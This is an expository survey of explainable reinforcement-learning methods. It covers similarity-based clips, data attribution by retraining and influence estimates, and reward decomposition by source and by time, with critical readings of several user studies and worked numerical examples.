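Towers recorded 60,000 pairs of observations and actions and showed viewers two clips of 50 frames each. At ten frames per second, each clip lasts five seconds and the full recording lasts 100 minutes. Two clips can show different outcomes, which is useful when the game or the policy involves chance. However, the clips may be less independent than they seem, because the program excludes only the frames within 50 of the best match. If the best match is frame 12,000, the second clip could start at frame 12,051 of the same game.

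The method doesn't use Q-values, so it also works for PPO agents. It doesn't require retraining the agent or describing the game to the program.

### Clips of a whole skill

Five seconds is too short for some behaviours and too long for others. Towers gives the example of making a cup of tea and baking a cake, which take very different amounts of time. The Skill Explanation therefore shows a complete skill, a sequence of actions the agent repeats with a common goal. A program divides the recordings into skills, identifies the skill the agent is using now, and plays another instance of it that contains a similar observation. The clip can start before the matching moment, so the viewer may also see what led up to it.

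The Plan Explanation adds a description of the skill to each clip, written by someone who has watched examples of it. It is based on a network of skills, with the probability that each one follows another. In one such network for Breakout, where the player moves a bat to keep a ball in play, the agent starts by moving right to hit the ball and then usually waits for it to come down again. But the program could only identify the current skill, so viewers saw a caption for that skill and not the rest of the plan.

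Both explanations depend on how well the program finds skills. Towers used a clustering method that Zahavy and colleagues published in 2016, and used an alignment score to compare its output on four games of Breakout with three skills labelled by hand: waiting, moving left to hit the ball, and moving right to hit it. The score for two clips is the number of matching actions in their best-matching stretch, minus the number of actions skipped to line them up, divided by the length of the shorter clip. The sequence "left, left, left, right, right, right" and the same sequence with a pause in the middle have six matches and one skip, so they score 5/6.

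The average similarity between clips was 0.49 to 0.56 for the same hand-labelled skill and 0.33 to 0.41 for different ones. For the automatic skills, the ranges overlapped, at 0.49 to 0.78 for the same skill and 0.44 to 0.64 for different ones. Clips of one automatic skill resembled clips of another (0.64) more than each other (0.60). Some automatic skills lasted a single action and others several hundred.

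The most likely reason is that the clustering method ignores the agent's actions, so it can group moving left with moving right. The test also favoured the hand-made labels, because two of them are defined by the direction of movement and the score measures whether actions match.

### When a similar moment misleads

The Dataset Similarity Explanation has a related gap, because it compares observations without checking that the agent took the same action. If the drone from the earlier example is about to fly down to the coins, the closest recorded moment might be one where a random exploratory move sent it up. The clip would then show the drone reaching the treasure chest, and a viewer would reasonably take this as a preview of what the drone is about to do. Searching only records with the same action would fix this. A second search, among records with a different action, would show what happened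 when the agent did something else.

Results also depend on the embedding. Towers took the activity of a hidden layer in the agent's own network and compressed it with principal component analysis and then t-SNE. The advantage of using the agent's network is that two screens count as similar when the network represents them similarly, regardless of whether a person would see them as similar. However, t-SNE is designed for visualising data. It keeps close neighbours together but distorts longer distances, and the standard version cannot add a new observation to an existing map. In later work Towers switched to an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it.

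A search in any embedding will always find a nearest recording, however far away it is. When the agent meets something entirely new, the viewer will still get two clips, and they will look as relevant as any others. Printing the distance beside each clip would at least help the viewer notice a poor match.

Towers also assumes that the agent behaves similarly in similar situations, which should hold for a fixed agent. If training continues, the recordings come from an earlier policy. Recording another 60,000 steps takes little effort in a simulator but much more with a physical robot.

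### What 26 students thought of the clips

Towers asked 26 university students to judge all three explanations and two kinds of saliency map, using moments from Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. On a five-point scale, they rated how much they agreed that they understood how the agent works, that the explanation was detailed enough, that it was satisfying, and that they could predict the next action. The Plan Explanation averaged 4.0, the Dataset Similarity Explanation 3.5 and the Skill Explanation 3.3. Both saliency maps averaged 2.5.

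These ratings are opinions, as Towers acknowledges. The students said whether they could predict the agent's next action, but they didn't have to predict it. Towers later gave 100 people a task with right answers. The students also preferred Skill Explanations to saliency maps even though the skills were often incoherent, so a good rating doesn't guarantee that the clips make sense as explanations. The top-rated method differs from the Skill Explanation only by a caption that a person wrote after watching the agent, so it is the least automatic of the three.

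Each student also compared nine pairs of explanations side by side, choosing one or declaring a tie. Towers reports that people preferred the new explanations to saliency maps 83.3% of the time on average, and the Plan Explanation 100% of the time. The published percentages don't fit the number of students. All 72 are multiples of one sixth, rounded to whole numbers, but 26 answers per pair could give 15% or 19%, not 17%. Six answers per pair would produce this pattern, and Towers doesn't explain the discrepancy. If there were six, even a unanimous result would be compatible (at the usual 95% level) with a true preference of only 54%. The gap between the Skill Explanation's 87% against saliency maps and the Dataset Similarity Explanation's 63% would represent one or two people per comparison.

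Towers also suggests that saliency maps require more knowledge of the game, because their ratings fell by 0.2 and 0.25 in Seaquest, which few students knew. But the rating of the Dataset Similarity Explanation fell almost as much, by 0.15.

### Removing training data to see what changes

To find out whether some data caused a decision, one can train the agent again without them. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, did this for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and never acts during training. Retraining without each trajectory in turn would take too long, so they removed whole groups:

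1. A sequence model, which is a network for ordered data, turns each trajectory into a list of numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar trajectories and chooses the number of groups itself. It made 10 clusters from 60 trajectories in a grid world, 8 from 717 in Seaquest, and 10 from 1,000 in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The researchers first cut the Seaquest and HalfCheetah recordings into pieces of 30 and 25 steps.
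3. For each cluster, they train a new agent on everything else, keeping all other conditions the same, including the network's initial weights.
4. They give every new agent the situation in question, and keep the clusters whose removal changes the action most.
5. If several clusters tie, they choose the one whose removal changes the data set as a whole least, measured by an embedding of the entire set.

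Suppose the original agent moves right. Without cluster A it still moves right, but without B or without C it moves down. The decision is attributed to B if removing B alters the data less than removing C does, because the aim is to find the smallest change in the data that would have changed the decision.

In one grid-world case, the agent moved right from a cell near the corner. One of the three trajectories offered as an explanation passed through that cell, but the others were some distance away. A search for similar moments would probably have missed them. However, the retraining tests only whole clusters. The program then shows the user the three trajectories in the cluster that best match the current situation, so the final choice is again based on similarity.

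Removing one cluster at a time also misses redundant causes. If B and C each contain enough examples to teach the agent to move right, removing only one of them does not change the action. As written, the procedure names a cluster even when no removal changes the action, because every cluster scores zero and step 5 still picks one.

In Seaquest, removing any of the eight clusters changed the agent's action in 90% to 94% of situations, so a changed action does little to show which cluster mattered. The table lists four of the clusters, with each agent's estimate of the reward it would collect from the start of the game.

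| Cluster removed | Estimated reward | Share of decisions attributed to this cluster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | |
| Cluster 3 | 3.0 | 3% |
| Cluster 0 | 50.9 | 11% |
| Cluster 7 | 89.2 | 26% |
| Cluster 5 | 87.3 | 31% |

When retrained without cluster 3, the agent predicted almost no reward, yet the method rarely attributes decisions to that cluster. It attributes more than half of them to clusters 5 and 7, whose removal did not lower the predicted reward. Removing either of these two also changes the data set's embedding least, which suggests that the tie-break determines many of these attributions. Retraining without a random group of trajectories of the same size would show how many of the changed actions depend on a cluster's content.

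Deshmukh and colleagues also asked ten people who knew the grid world to pick the trajectory that best explained a move. In 70% of cases, people chose one the method had selected over a random trajectory or one from another cluster. The researchers took the other 30% as evidence that people misjudge what drives an agent. That conclusion assumes the method is right, which is in doubt because a trajectory can look relevant without having influenced anything.

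Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the original study in a paper named after it, *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, and could confirm only some of the original claims. Distant trajectories did influence decisions in the grid world. The clusters had recognisable themes there, but not in Seaquest or HalfCheetah. A new study with 20 people was inconclusive. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also criticise attributing each decision to a single cluster, since a decision may depend on several.

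Relevant behaviour is harder to find in long trajectories because one recording can contain several behaviours. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides offline recordings into segments of distinct behaviour and attributes actions to those segments.

### Behaviours that pull in different directions

*TREX* adapts the retraining idea to agents with several objectives, such as a robot that should run fast and save energy. The user sets a weight for each objective. For each choice of weights, the researchers record 25 runs of a trained agent, cut them into overlapping pieces of 20 steps and group similar pieces. They then train one copy of the agent on all the recordings, and further copies on the recordings with one group left out each time.

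For each objective, they calculate the relative loss of reward when a group is missing, and compare the losses:

$$\Delta R^i = \frac{R^i_{\text{all}} - R^i_{\text{without}}}{R^i_{\text{all}}}, \qquad \text{score} = \left| w_1 \Delta R^1 - w_2 \Delta R^2 \right|$$

Here w₁ and w₂ are the user's weights. A group scores highly if removing it helps one objective and hurts the other. A group that matters equally to both objectives scores near zero, so the score measures influence on the trade-off and can be low even for behaviour that the agent needs for both.

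With equal weights on HalfCheetah, the full copy earned 1,781 for speed and 2,129 for saving energy. Without one group of pieces, speed rose to 2,387 and energy saving fell to 1,813. The relative losses are −0.34 and 0.15, which gives a score of 0.24. (*TREX* lists 0.49, the difference before weighting.) Videos of that group show small, slow hops, so it makes sense that a robot trained without them runs faster and uses more energy. Removing a group of long strides had the opposite effect. When speed had three times the weight of energy saving, no removal changed either objective by more than 5%, perhaps because the robot could learn the same behaviour from the remaining pieces.

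All of this applies to the copies, which learn from recordings of the finished agent. The method can therefore show which behaviours a copy needs in its training data, but not which experiences produced the original policy. The copies can also be inaccurate. In one Swimmer setting, the full copy scored 70 for speed and the original agent scored 51, a gap about as large as the biggest effect of removing any group.

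### Tracing a language model's answer to human preferences

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. A bad answer may therefore result from misleading comparisons.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, search for those comparisons in the reward model's feature space, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the score. They represent each comparison by the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. They start with the comparison nearest to the bad answer and add more until some weighted average of the set, with no negative weights, matches the answer's features or comes as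 close as the training data allow.

Because the score is a linear function of the features, the same weights reproduce the score. If two comparisons have score gaps of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the bad answer scores 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6. Many different sets of comparisons could give the same total, so the arithmetic can't establish that these ones caused the score. The search finds analogous comparisons in a space where similar things get similar scores.

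To test the explanations, the researchers made the reward model unlearn the selected comparisons by running its training in reverse on them, and then trained the language model further. For one small model, GPT-4 compared answers to new prompts with those the model gave before reinforcement learning, and the share it preferred rose from 68.0% to 78.5%. On the prompts that had originally gone badly, GPT-4 preferred the new answers in 73% to 81% of cases, depending on the model and task. The researchers take this as proof that the explanations are faithful, but the language model also had extra training on those prompts, which could explain some of the gain. A stricter test would unlearn an equal number of other comparisons, or retrain the reward model without the selected ones.

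### Agents that collect their own training data

PPO agents are harder to analyse in this way because they learn from their own play. Each round of training changes the policy, and the new policy collects the data for the next round. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the difficulty by looking at one round at a time. For each record in the latest batch, they estimate how far it pushed the policy towards the action they want to explain:

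$$I_i = \sum_j \nabla f(\theta_j) \cdot \nabla L(\theta_j, z_i)$$

Here zᵢ is the record, θⱼ is the network's weights at update j, L is the PPO training objective and f is the logarithm of the action's probability. The sum covers the updates that used the record. Each gradient ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases L or f fastest. In a network with two weights, a record might change them by (0.2, −0.1), while the action becomes more likely in the direction (0.5, 0.3). The dot product is 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07, which is positive, so the record made the action more likely.

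Hu and colleagues followed a driving agent as it learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the most influential records were any in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, the top records came from situations where the agent was close behind another car. Near the end of training, most influence scores were close to zero and the top records had no clear pattern. The experience that best explains a behaviour therefore depends on the stage of training examined, and the last batch may not help explain why the finished agent behaves as it does.

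The scores can also help developers find faults in training. FrozenLake is a game about crossing ice without falling into holes. When f was replaced by a measure of overall return, the most harmful records in this game tended to have wrong advantage estimates, which counted good moves as bad or bad moves as good. Filtering out harmful records made training faster. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) reports a similar benefit from filtering when PPO trains language models to reason.

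Researchers have to decide what "without this record" means when they look beyond one round. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes between replaying the later data exactly as they were and letting the changed agent collect new data. Suppose the drone finds the treasure chest by accident on its tenth flight and often returns. If we delete the tenth flight and replay the rest, the drone still learns about the chest from the later visits, so little changes. If the drone has to fly again after the deletion, it may never find the chest. Rege proves that replay results can't in general show what would happen with new data, and gives an example in which a record helps by one measure and harms by the other.

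In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect with new data by following a small change in the weights through later updates. Their method can also include the change's effect on which data the agent collects. In LunarLander, some records looked harmful within one round but helped in the long run. To check their estimates, they removed groups of records and retrained the agent over two rounds. The rank correlation between estimated and observed effects, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.19 on one robot task and 0.22 on another. For a method that ignores later updates, it was 0.06 and 0.14. Including the effect on data collection made almost no difference, though two rounds give that effect little time to build up.

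A correlation of 0.2 is enough to be useful for filtering, where errors about individual records can average out. Across six tasks, filtering by these estimates reduced the new play needed to reach a given performance by 43% on average. Finding which experiences led to one particular move, however, requires accurate individual scores. Chance in retraining may account for some of the disagreement, but with a correlation this low, a list of the ten most influential records would be a weak basis for explaining the move.

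## Dividing expected reward by its source

A clip can show the drone flying down to some coins, but viewers have to guess whether it went there for the coins. The Q-value of 3.52 doesn't settle this either, since it is the total expected reward from all sources. Reward decomposition instead learns a separate Q-value for each named source of reward.

Developers often have the necessary names already. Anyone who writes a reward function has to think about which events should gain or lose points, as Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. Normally the program adds up the rewards and gives the agent only the total. Erwig and colleagues instead had the programmer label each reward with a type, and passed the labelled amounts to the agent. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward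 Decomposition*, worked out how to train such an agent so that its separate predictions are correct.

### One Q-value per source

If C is the set of reward types, the reward and the Q-value are both sums:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} R_c(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} Q_c(s,a)$$

Each component Q_c counts only the future reward of type c. The agent still takes the action with the highest total, so its aim doesn't change. For the drone, the components are:

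| | Coins | Chest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move down | 3.52 | 0 | 3.52 |
| Move up | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The choice is now clearly between coins and a chest. As Towers and colleagues note, the components still don't show when the points arrive. (*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) divides each component by time as well.)

Training works much as it does for an ordinary DQN agent, except that every component has its own target:

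$$a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{c \in C} Q_c(s',a'), \qquad y_c = r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+)$$

Here s′ is the next situation, r_c is the reward of type c that the agent just received, and y_c is the target that training moves Q_c towards. If the episode has ended, the target is r_c. All the components use the same next action, a⁺, which has the highest *total*, even if a different action would be better for one of them.

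Suppose the drone is one step before the fork, and each component is calculated using the next action that is best for that component alone. The coin component is about 3.3, which requires going down, and the chest component is about 3.1, which requires going up. Their sum is 6.4, but the drone can take only one path, so the most it can get is 3.3. If it could end the flight at once by taking a prize with a Q-value of 5, it would refuse the better option because 5 is less than 6.4.

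HRA, an earlier method designed to speed up learning, has this flaw. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and treasure. The agent stood directly below a treasure worth 15 points and walked into a wall until the episode ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode. For any other move, the gold component was calculated as if the agent would then collect gold, and the treasure component as if it would come back for the treasure, so the move's total value included both rewards.

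Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that components updated with a shared next action converge to the correct values, provided the problem is small enough to store every Q-value in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but the network they trained on Cliffworld came very close to the exact values. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023), which adds clips to the reward components, still uses HRA to introduce reward decomposition.

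Erwig and colleagues used another training rule, based on an algorithm called SARSA. It updates each component using the next action chosen by the policy the agent follows during training, including its random exploratory moves. The components are then consistent with one another, but they estimate the expected reward of an agent that still sometimes acts at random.

### Explaining why one action beat another

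To explain a choice, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the components of the rejected action from those of the preferred one. The result is a reward difference explanation:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

For the drone, the difference is +3.52 for coins and −3.26 for the chest. With many reward types, the list of differences gets too long to take in. A minimal sufficient explanation shortens it by keeping only the differences needed to justify the choice.

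Suppose a delivery robot prefers the main road to a path through a park. The main road is better for punctuality (+5), battery use (+3) and a smooth ride (+1), but worse for pedestrian safety (−4) and noise (−2). The explanation takes four steps:

1. Add up the sizes of the disadvantages. Here d = 4 + 2 = 6.
2. Find the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds d. Punctuality alone gives 5, which isn't enough. Punctuality and battery use give 8, so these two form the positive part, MSX⁺.
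3. Remove the smallest advantage from MSX⁺ and add up what is left. Here v = 8 − 3 = 5.
4. Find the smallest set of disadvantages whose total size exceeds v. Pedestrian safety alone gives 4, so noise has to be included too. These two form the negative part, MSX⁻.

The positive part shows that punctuality and battery use together outweigh all the main road's disadvantages combined. The negative part shows why battery use is needed, since safety and noise together outweigh punctuality alone. If several sets of the same size qualify, the method uses the one with the largest total.

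In this example, the explanation leaves out only one of the five items. If the safety difference were −2.5 instead of −4, punctuality alone would be enough, and the explanation would shrink to punctuality against safety, so a modest change in one prediction can halve the list. When the preferred action has no disadvantages, both sets are empty, which a user could easily mistake for a missing explanation.

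Erwig and colleagues tested these explanations in a game where an agent gathers fruit and risks being struck by lightning. They used nine reward types, one for lightning and one for each of eight fruit locations. For most pairs of actions, one reward type was enough to explain why the agent preferred one action to the other. In one situation, a single fruit gave moving right an advantage of 0.14 over moving left, which outweighed a total disadvantage of about 0.12 from other reward types. Explaining why the agent moved right instead of up took three fruits, with a combined advantage of 0.22 against a disadvantage of 0.20. The length of an explanation depends on how the programmer divides the reward. Using a single type for all fruit would make the explanations shorter, but they wouldn't show which fruit the agent was after.

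### Continuous actions and actor-critic agents

A robot that can turn its joints by any amount has no short list of actions to compare. For such agents, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measure how strongly each component pulls on the action:

$$I_i = \lambda \left\| \nabla_a Q(s,a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,a) \right\|$$

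Here Q₍¬ᵢ₎ is the total without component i, λ is a step size, and each gradient ∇ₐ is taken with respect to the action rather than the network's weights. The difference between the two gradients is the gradient of component i, so a component can be very large and have no influence if the agent will collect the same amount whatever it does next. Anyone who reads the components of a single action can therefore mistake a large component for a reason the agent chose that action.

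MacGlashan and colleagues built their method on soft actor-critic, which trains a policy to choose actions that its critics rate highly. Their first version performed much worse than ordinary soft actor-critic, partly because of a problem resembling the flaw in HRA. Soft actor-critic keeps two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating value. The first version took the lower estimate for each component separately, which mixed predictions from both critics and made the total too low. Taking every component from the critic with the lower total worked better. With this change and a method for reconciling conflicting updates from the components, the agent slightly outperformed ordinary soft actor-critic across eight tasks.

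### Faults that the total conceals

Both groups found problems in LunarLander by examining the parts of the expected reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues divided the reward into eight types, including a crash penalty, a landing bonus and several shaping rewards, which developers add to guide an agent while it learns. When the agent was near the ground, shaping rewards for low speed and for being close to the pad dominated the minimal sufficient explanations, although the researchers had expected its choices to depend mostly on avoiding a crash.

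They took this as a warning that the agent was pursuing the guidance more than the real objective, which is possible. But a Q-value assumes that the agent follows its policy after the action in question, and a skilled lander can usually recover from one bad move. Its predicted crash penalty may then be almost the same for every action, even if that penalty shaped everything it learned.

Some faults are easier to interpret. In the HRA lander, components that could only lose points had large positive Q-values. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. It produced small positive values early on, and later updates amplified them. MacGlashan and colleagues' crash component also drifted above zero. They forced it to stay negative, which made the predictions easier to read but didn't improve the landings.

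They also noticed that the predicted landing bonus stayed flat after touchdown, when it should have risen. The simulator waits many steps before it gives the bonus, and the agent's observations don't change in the meantime, so the prediction couldn't reflect how long the agent had been waiting. Adding a timer to the observations improved the prediction. In a walking task, influence scores suggested that the expected penalty for falling was keeping the robot still early in training. Starting that penalty at 1% of its full weight and raising it gradually got the robot moving sooner.

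### Reward bars and people without AI training

Unlike developers, most people don't know what a reward component is. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested the method on 124 people, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent must attack one quarter of the map at each decision. The agent earns points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points if it or its allies suffer damage. Six reward types covered the damage and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

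All participants saw the map, the agent's actions and the score. One group saw nothing else, one also saw saliency maps, one also saw bars for the reward components of each action, and one saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack before seeing its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made decisions. The researchers graded these descriptions, giving 25% for each of four basic ideas, such as the aim of maximising the score, with small adjustments for finer points and errors.

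Only the group that saw both bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). Anderson and colleagues also compared everyone who saw bars with everyone who didn't, and found a significant advantage for bars (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). The advantage for bars is compatible with the first result because pooling the groups roughly doubles the number of people compared. But one of the two groups that saw bars also saw saliency maps, so the pooled result doesn't establish that bars alone are enough.

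Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 had seen bars. The tutorial had told them that the bars showed the AI's prediction of its future score, so some may have been repeating the label. Eight people, all of whom had seen bars, noticed that the agent predicted heavy losses from hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, which is harder to explain as repeating the label.

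They had found a real flaw. Anderson and colleagues trained the agent with the SARSA-style rule, so its Q-values accounted for random moves that sometimes hit allies. The agent stopped making random moves after training, but its Q-values still included the predicted losses. The bars faithfully showed the values the agent used to choose its actions, but those values no longer accurately predicted what would happen.

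Better descriptions didn't lead to reliably better predictions. No explanation was best throughout, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. When the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, no group beat random guessing, and everyone who had only bars got one of these decisions wrong. At three other decisions, people with both explanations were the least accurate and the control group was the most accurate. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Some complained of having too much to consider.

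The prediction task was demanding because participants had to apply what they had learned from earlier explanations to a new map. But it is closer than a written description to what people need from an explanation.

### Putting the sources into a sentence

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, replace the bars with a sentence about the objects that matter. They train extra networks, called influence predictors, on the agent's experience without changing the agent itself. In their grid-world study, each predictor learns from one source of reward, with this target:

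$$U_c(s,a) \leftarrow |r_c| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s',a')$$

The absolute value turns a penalty into a positive number, so a predictor for dangerous objects gives high values near them. When a user asks why the agent didn't go another way, a program simulates both routes and averages each predictor's output along each route. It then fills in a template to produce an explanation, for example that the other route passes through areas influenced by the dangerous blue obstacles and that the chosen route "feels safer".

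These predictors don't divide the agent's Q-value. As in HRA, each one is computed as if the agent will next take the action that maximizes that predictor's own value, which for the danger predictor means heading straight for the danger. The predictors also used a discount factor of 0.5, while the agent used 0.99. A penalty ten steps away therefore counts for about a thousandth of its size, and the danger predictor mostly measures how close the danger is. Its output is good evidence that a route passes near something harmful, but weaker evidence that the agent avoided the route for that reason. When Alabdulkarim and colleagues combined the two predictors to guess the agent's action, the guesses were right 72% of the time, and more often where an influence was strong.

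The Crafter experiment used 15 predictors, each trained with PPO on the agent's own play. Their combined values differed from the agent's by only about 3% on average across nine runs, probably because the predictors now estimated the reward the agent itself would collect.

The researchers tested the grid-world explanations on 81 people recruited online. An agent had to reach a green square, and participants predicted which of two routes it would take. One kind of coloured shape was dangerous, but participants weren't told which. The researchers rigged the first round so that everyone guessed wrong, then showed each group a different explanation and scored the next two predictions.

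| Explanation | Both predictions right | Called the explanation useful |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential Explanation | 86% | 81% |
| Average Q-values of the two routes | 67% | 48% |
| Heatmap of the agent's values | 63% | 32% |
| None | 55% | |

For correct predictions, only the difference between Experiential Explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. With Experiential Explanations, 18 of 21 people predicted correctly, compared with 14 of 21 with Q-values. On usefulness, Experiential Explanations did significantly better than both Q-values and heatmaps.

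In a typical Q-value explanation, participants read that the average was 9.84 if the agent went up and 9.66 if it went down. The two numbers differ by less than 2%, but a reader can't tell whether 0.18 is a large difference. An episode in this task can't earn more than 1 point, so the figures must be on some other scale, which the paper doesn't explain. Most importantly, the explanation leaves out the blue squares. Participants needed to learn which shape was dangerous, and even an expert couldn't work that out from two averages.

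The Experiential Explanation named the dangerous object, which was the one fact participants needed. Reward bars labelled "goal" and "blue squares" would have given them the same fact, but the study didn't include any. It therefore shows that people benefit from learning the source of a predicted loss, but not whether that information has to come in a sentence.

### Who decides what the sources are?

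Someone has to choose and name the reward components before reward decomposition can work. The 2026 survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* still presents the method with components supplied in advance. This takes little work when the reward is already a sum. MacGlashan and colleagues found that all eight of their test environments calculated the components separately, so they only had to pass them to the agent. The choice of components still matters. If Juozapaitis and colleagues had treated LunarLander's shaping rewards as one component, they couldn't have seen that speed and distance dominated.

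A language model can do some of this work if it has the reward code. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 read a reward function, identify its meaningful parts and rewrite the code to return each one separately. Their agent controlled pumps to keep the water in two tanks at set levels, and its reward penalised errors in each tank's level and abrupt changes to the pumps. The system doesn't need to retrain the agent, because it simulates what follows an action and adds up each part of the reward. In one case, the explanation was that the agent first reduced the error in the second tank and then worked on reducing both errors.

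The simulation gives the reward the agent would collect, which may differ from what its critic predicts. The example is also easy, because the parts are separate terms in a short formula. Kim and colleagues judged the resulting explanations themselves and didn't test them on users. A program could check that the parts add up to the original reward, but that wouldn't catch a misleading name for a part.

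Language models can also write the reward from a description of what people want. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) takes this approach and tests whether people think the trained agents follow the description. The method is meant to improve behaviour rather than explain it, but a reward based on written requirements should be easier to divide into parts that people recognise.

Some rewards have no hand-written code to divide into parts. Jenner and Gleave (2022) note in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that many goals are too complex to specify by hand, so developers use a reward model trained on human feedback. They suggest converting such a reward into a simpler equivalent and visualising it, which doesn't require named parts. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) instead train the agent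 to pick out separate features of its input that predict its actions and rewards.

Grimm and Singh's *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) presents a method that learns to divide a reward into parts that add up to the original, on the condition that pursuing one part doesn't also collect another. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a second condition, that the agent must be able to obtain each part. The drone's coins and chest meet both conditions, since each path leads to only one of them. A lander's fuel penalty and landing bonus probably wouldn't, because every landing uses fuel, yet a developer would want to see them separately. The learned parts have no names, so someone has to look at when each one gives reward and decide what to call it, and a wrong name would make even accurate numbers misleading.

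## Dividing expected reward by time and by future state

Dividing expected reward by time works for any reward function, because time steps don't have to be named the way sources of reward do. Temporal Reward Decomposition, which Towers and colleagues introduced with the drone example, replaces each Q-value with a list containing one predicted reward for each of the next N steps and one number for all the reward expected after that.

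### One prediction per time step

The method relies on the linearity of expectation, the rule that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. The rule holds even when the quantities depend on one another, as rewards usually do (a drone that has collected the first coin will probably collect the second). Towers and colleagues apply it repeatedly, taking one reward out of the sum each time:

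$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i r_i\Big] = \mathbb{E}[r_0] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^i r_i\Big] = \mathbb{E}[r_0] + \mathbb{E}[\gamma r_1] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=2}^{\infty}\gamma^i r_i\Big] = \cdots$$

After N rounds they stop and leave the rest as a remainder. For each action, the network then outputs N + 1 numbers:

$$\mathbf{q}(s,a) = \Big(\mathbb{E}[r_0],\ \mathbb{E}[\gamma r_1],\ \ldots,\ \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N-1} r_{N-1}],\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty}\gamma^i r_i\Big]\Big)$$

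These add up to the Q-value, so the agent can still choose the action with the highest total. With N = 4, the drone's list for moving down is [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81], and its list for moving up is [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26]. The totals are again 3.52 and 3.26, but the lists also show the coins arriving one step at a time and the delay before the chest. The last number combines all the remaining reward, so the second list only shows that the reward is four or more steps away. We would need N = 5 to separate the chest from anything that might follow it.

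The network needs more outputs as N grows. A game with 18 actions needs 18 outputs for ordinary Q-values and 738 when N is 40. To look further ahead without enlarging the network, Towers and colleagues let each number cover a group of w steps. Six groups of five, for example, cover the same 30 steps as 30 single predictions. With N = 2 and w = 2, the drone's lists become [0.95, 1.76, 0.81] and [0, 0, 3.26]. Grouping hides when a reward arrives within its group, and therefore how much it was discounted. The 0.95 in the first group could be a 1-point coin on the second step or 0.95 points on the first.

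### Learning from the next list

As in reward decomposition, every element has its own target, and all the targets use the same next action: a⁺, the one with the highest total in the next situation, s′. If q₀ to q₍N₋₁₎ are the single-step predictions and q_N is the remainder, the targets are:

$$y_0 = r, \qquad y_i = \gamma\, q_{i-1}(s',a^+) \ \text{ for } 1 \le i \le N-1, \qquad y_N = \gamma\,\big[q_{N-1}(s',a^+) + q_N(s',a^+)\big]$$

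Here r is the reward the agent just received. The loss is the average squared difference between the elements and their targets. If the episode has ended, every target except the first is zero.

The targets shift by one place because a reward that is four steps away now will be three steps away after the next move. Suppose the drone has just taken its first step down, for which it received nothing. The coins are now zero, one, two and three steps away, so an accurate list for the new situation is [1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0]. Multiplying by the discount factor of 0.95 gives [0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0]. Moving everything one place to the right leaves one number too many, so the last two, 0.81 and 0, are added together. The reward just received, 0, fills the empty first place. This gives the correct list for the previous situation, [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81].

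Towers and colleagues also tried a simpler loss that compared only the totals, but the individual predictions didn't converge to the right values. This makes sense, because [3.52, 0, 0, 0, 0] has the right total for moving down, so this loss cannot penalise it.

Only the first element learns directly from rewards the agent has received. The second learns from the network's own predictions for the first, the third from its predictions for the second, and so on. A forecast for 40 steps ahead therefore depends on a long chain of other forecasts. Towers feared that errors would build up along the chain and make training unstable, but found no sign of this in the Atari experiments.

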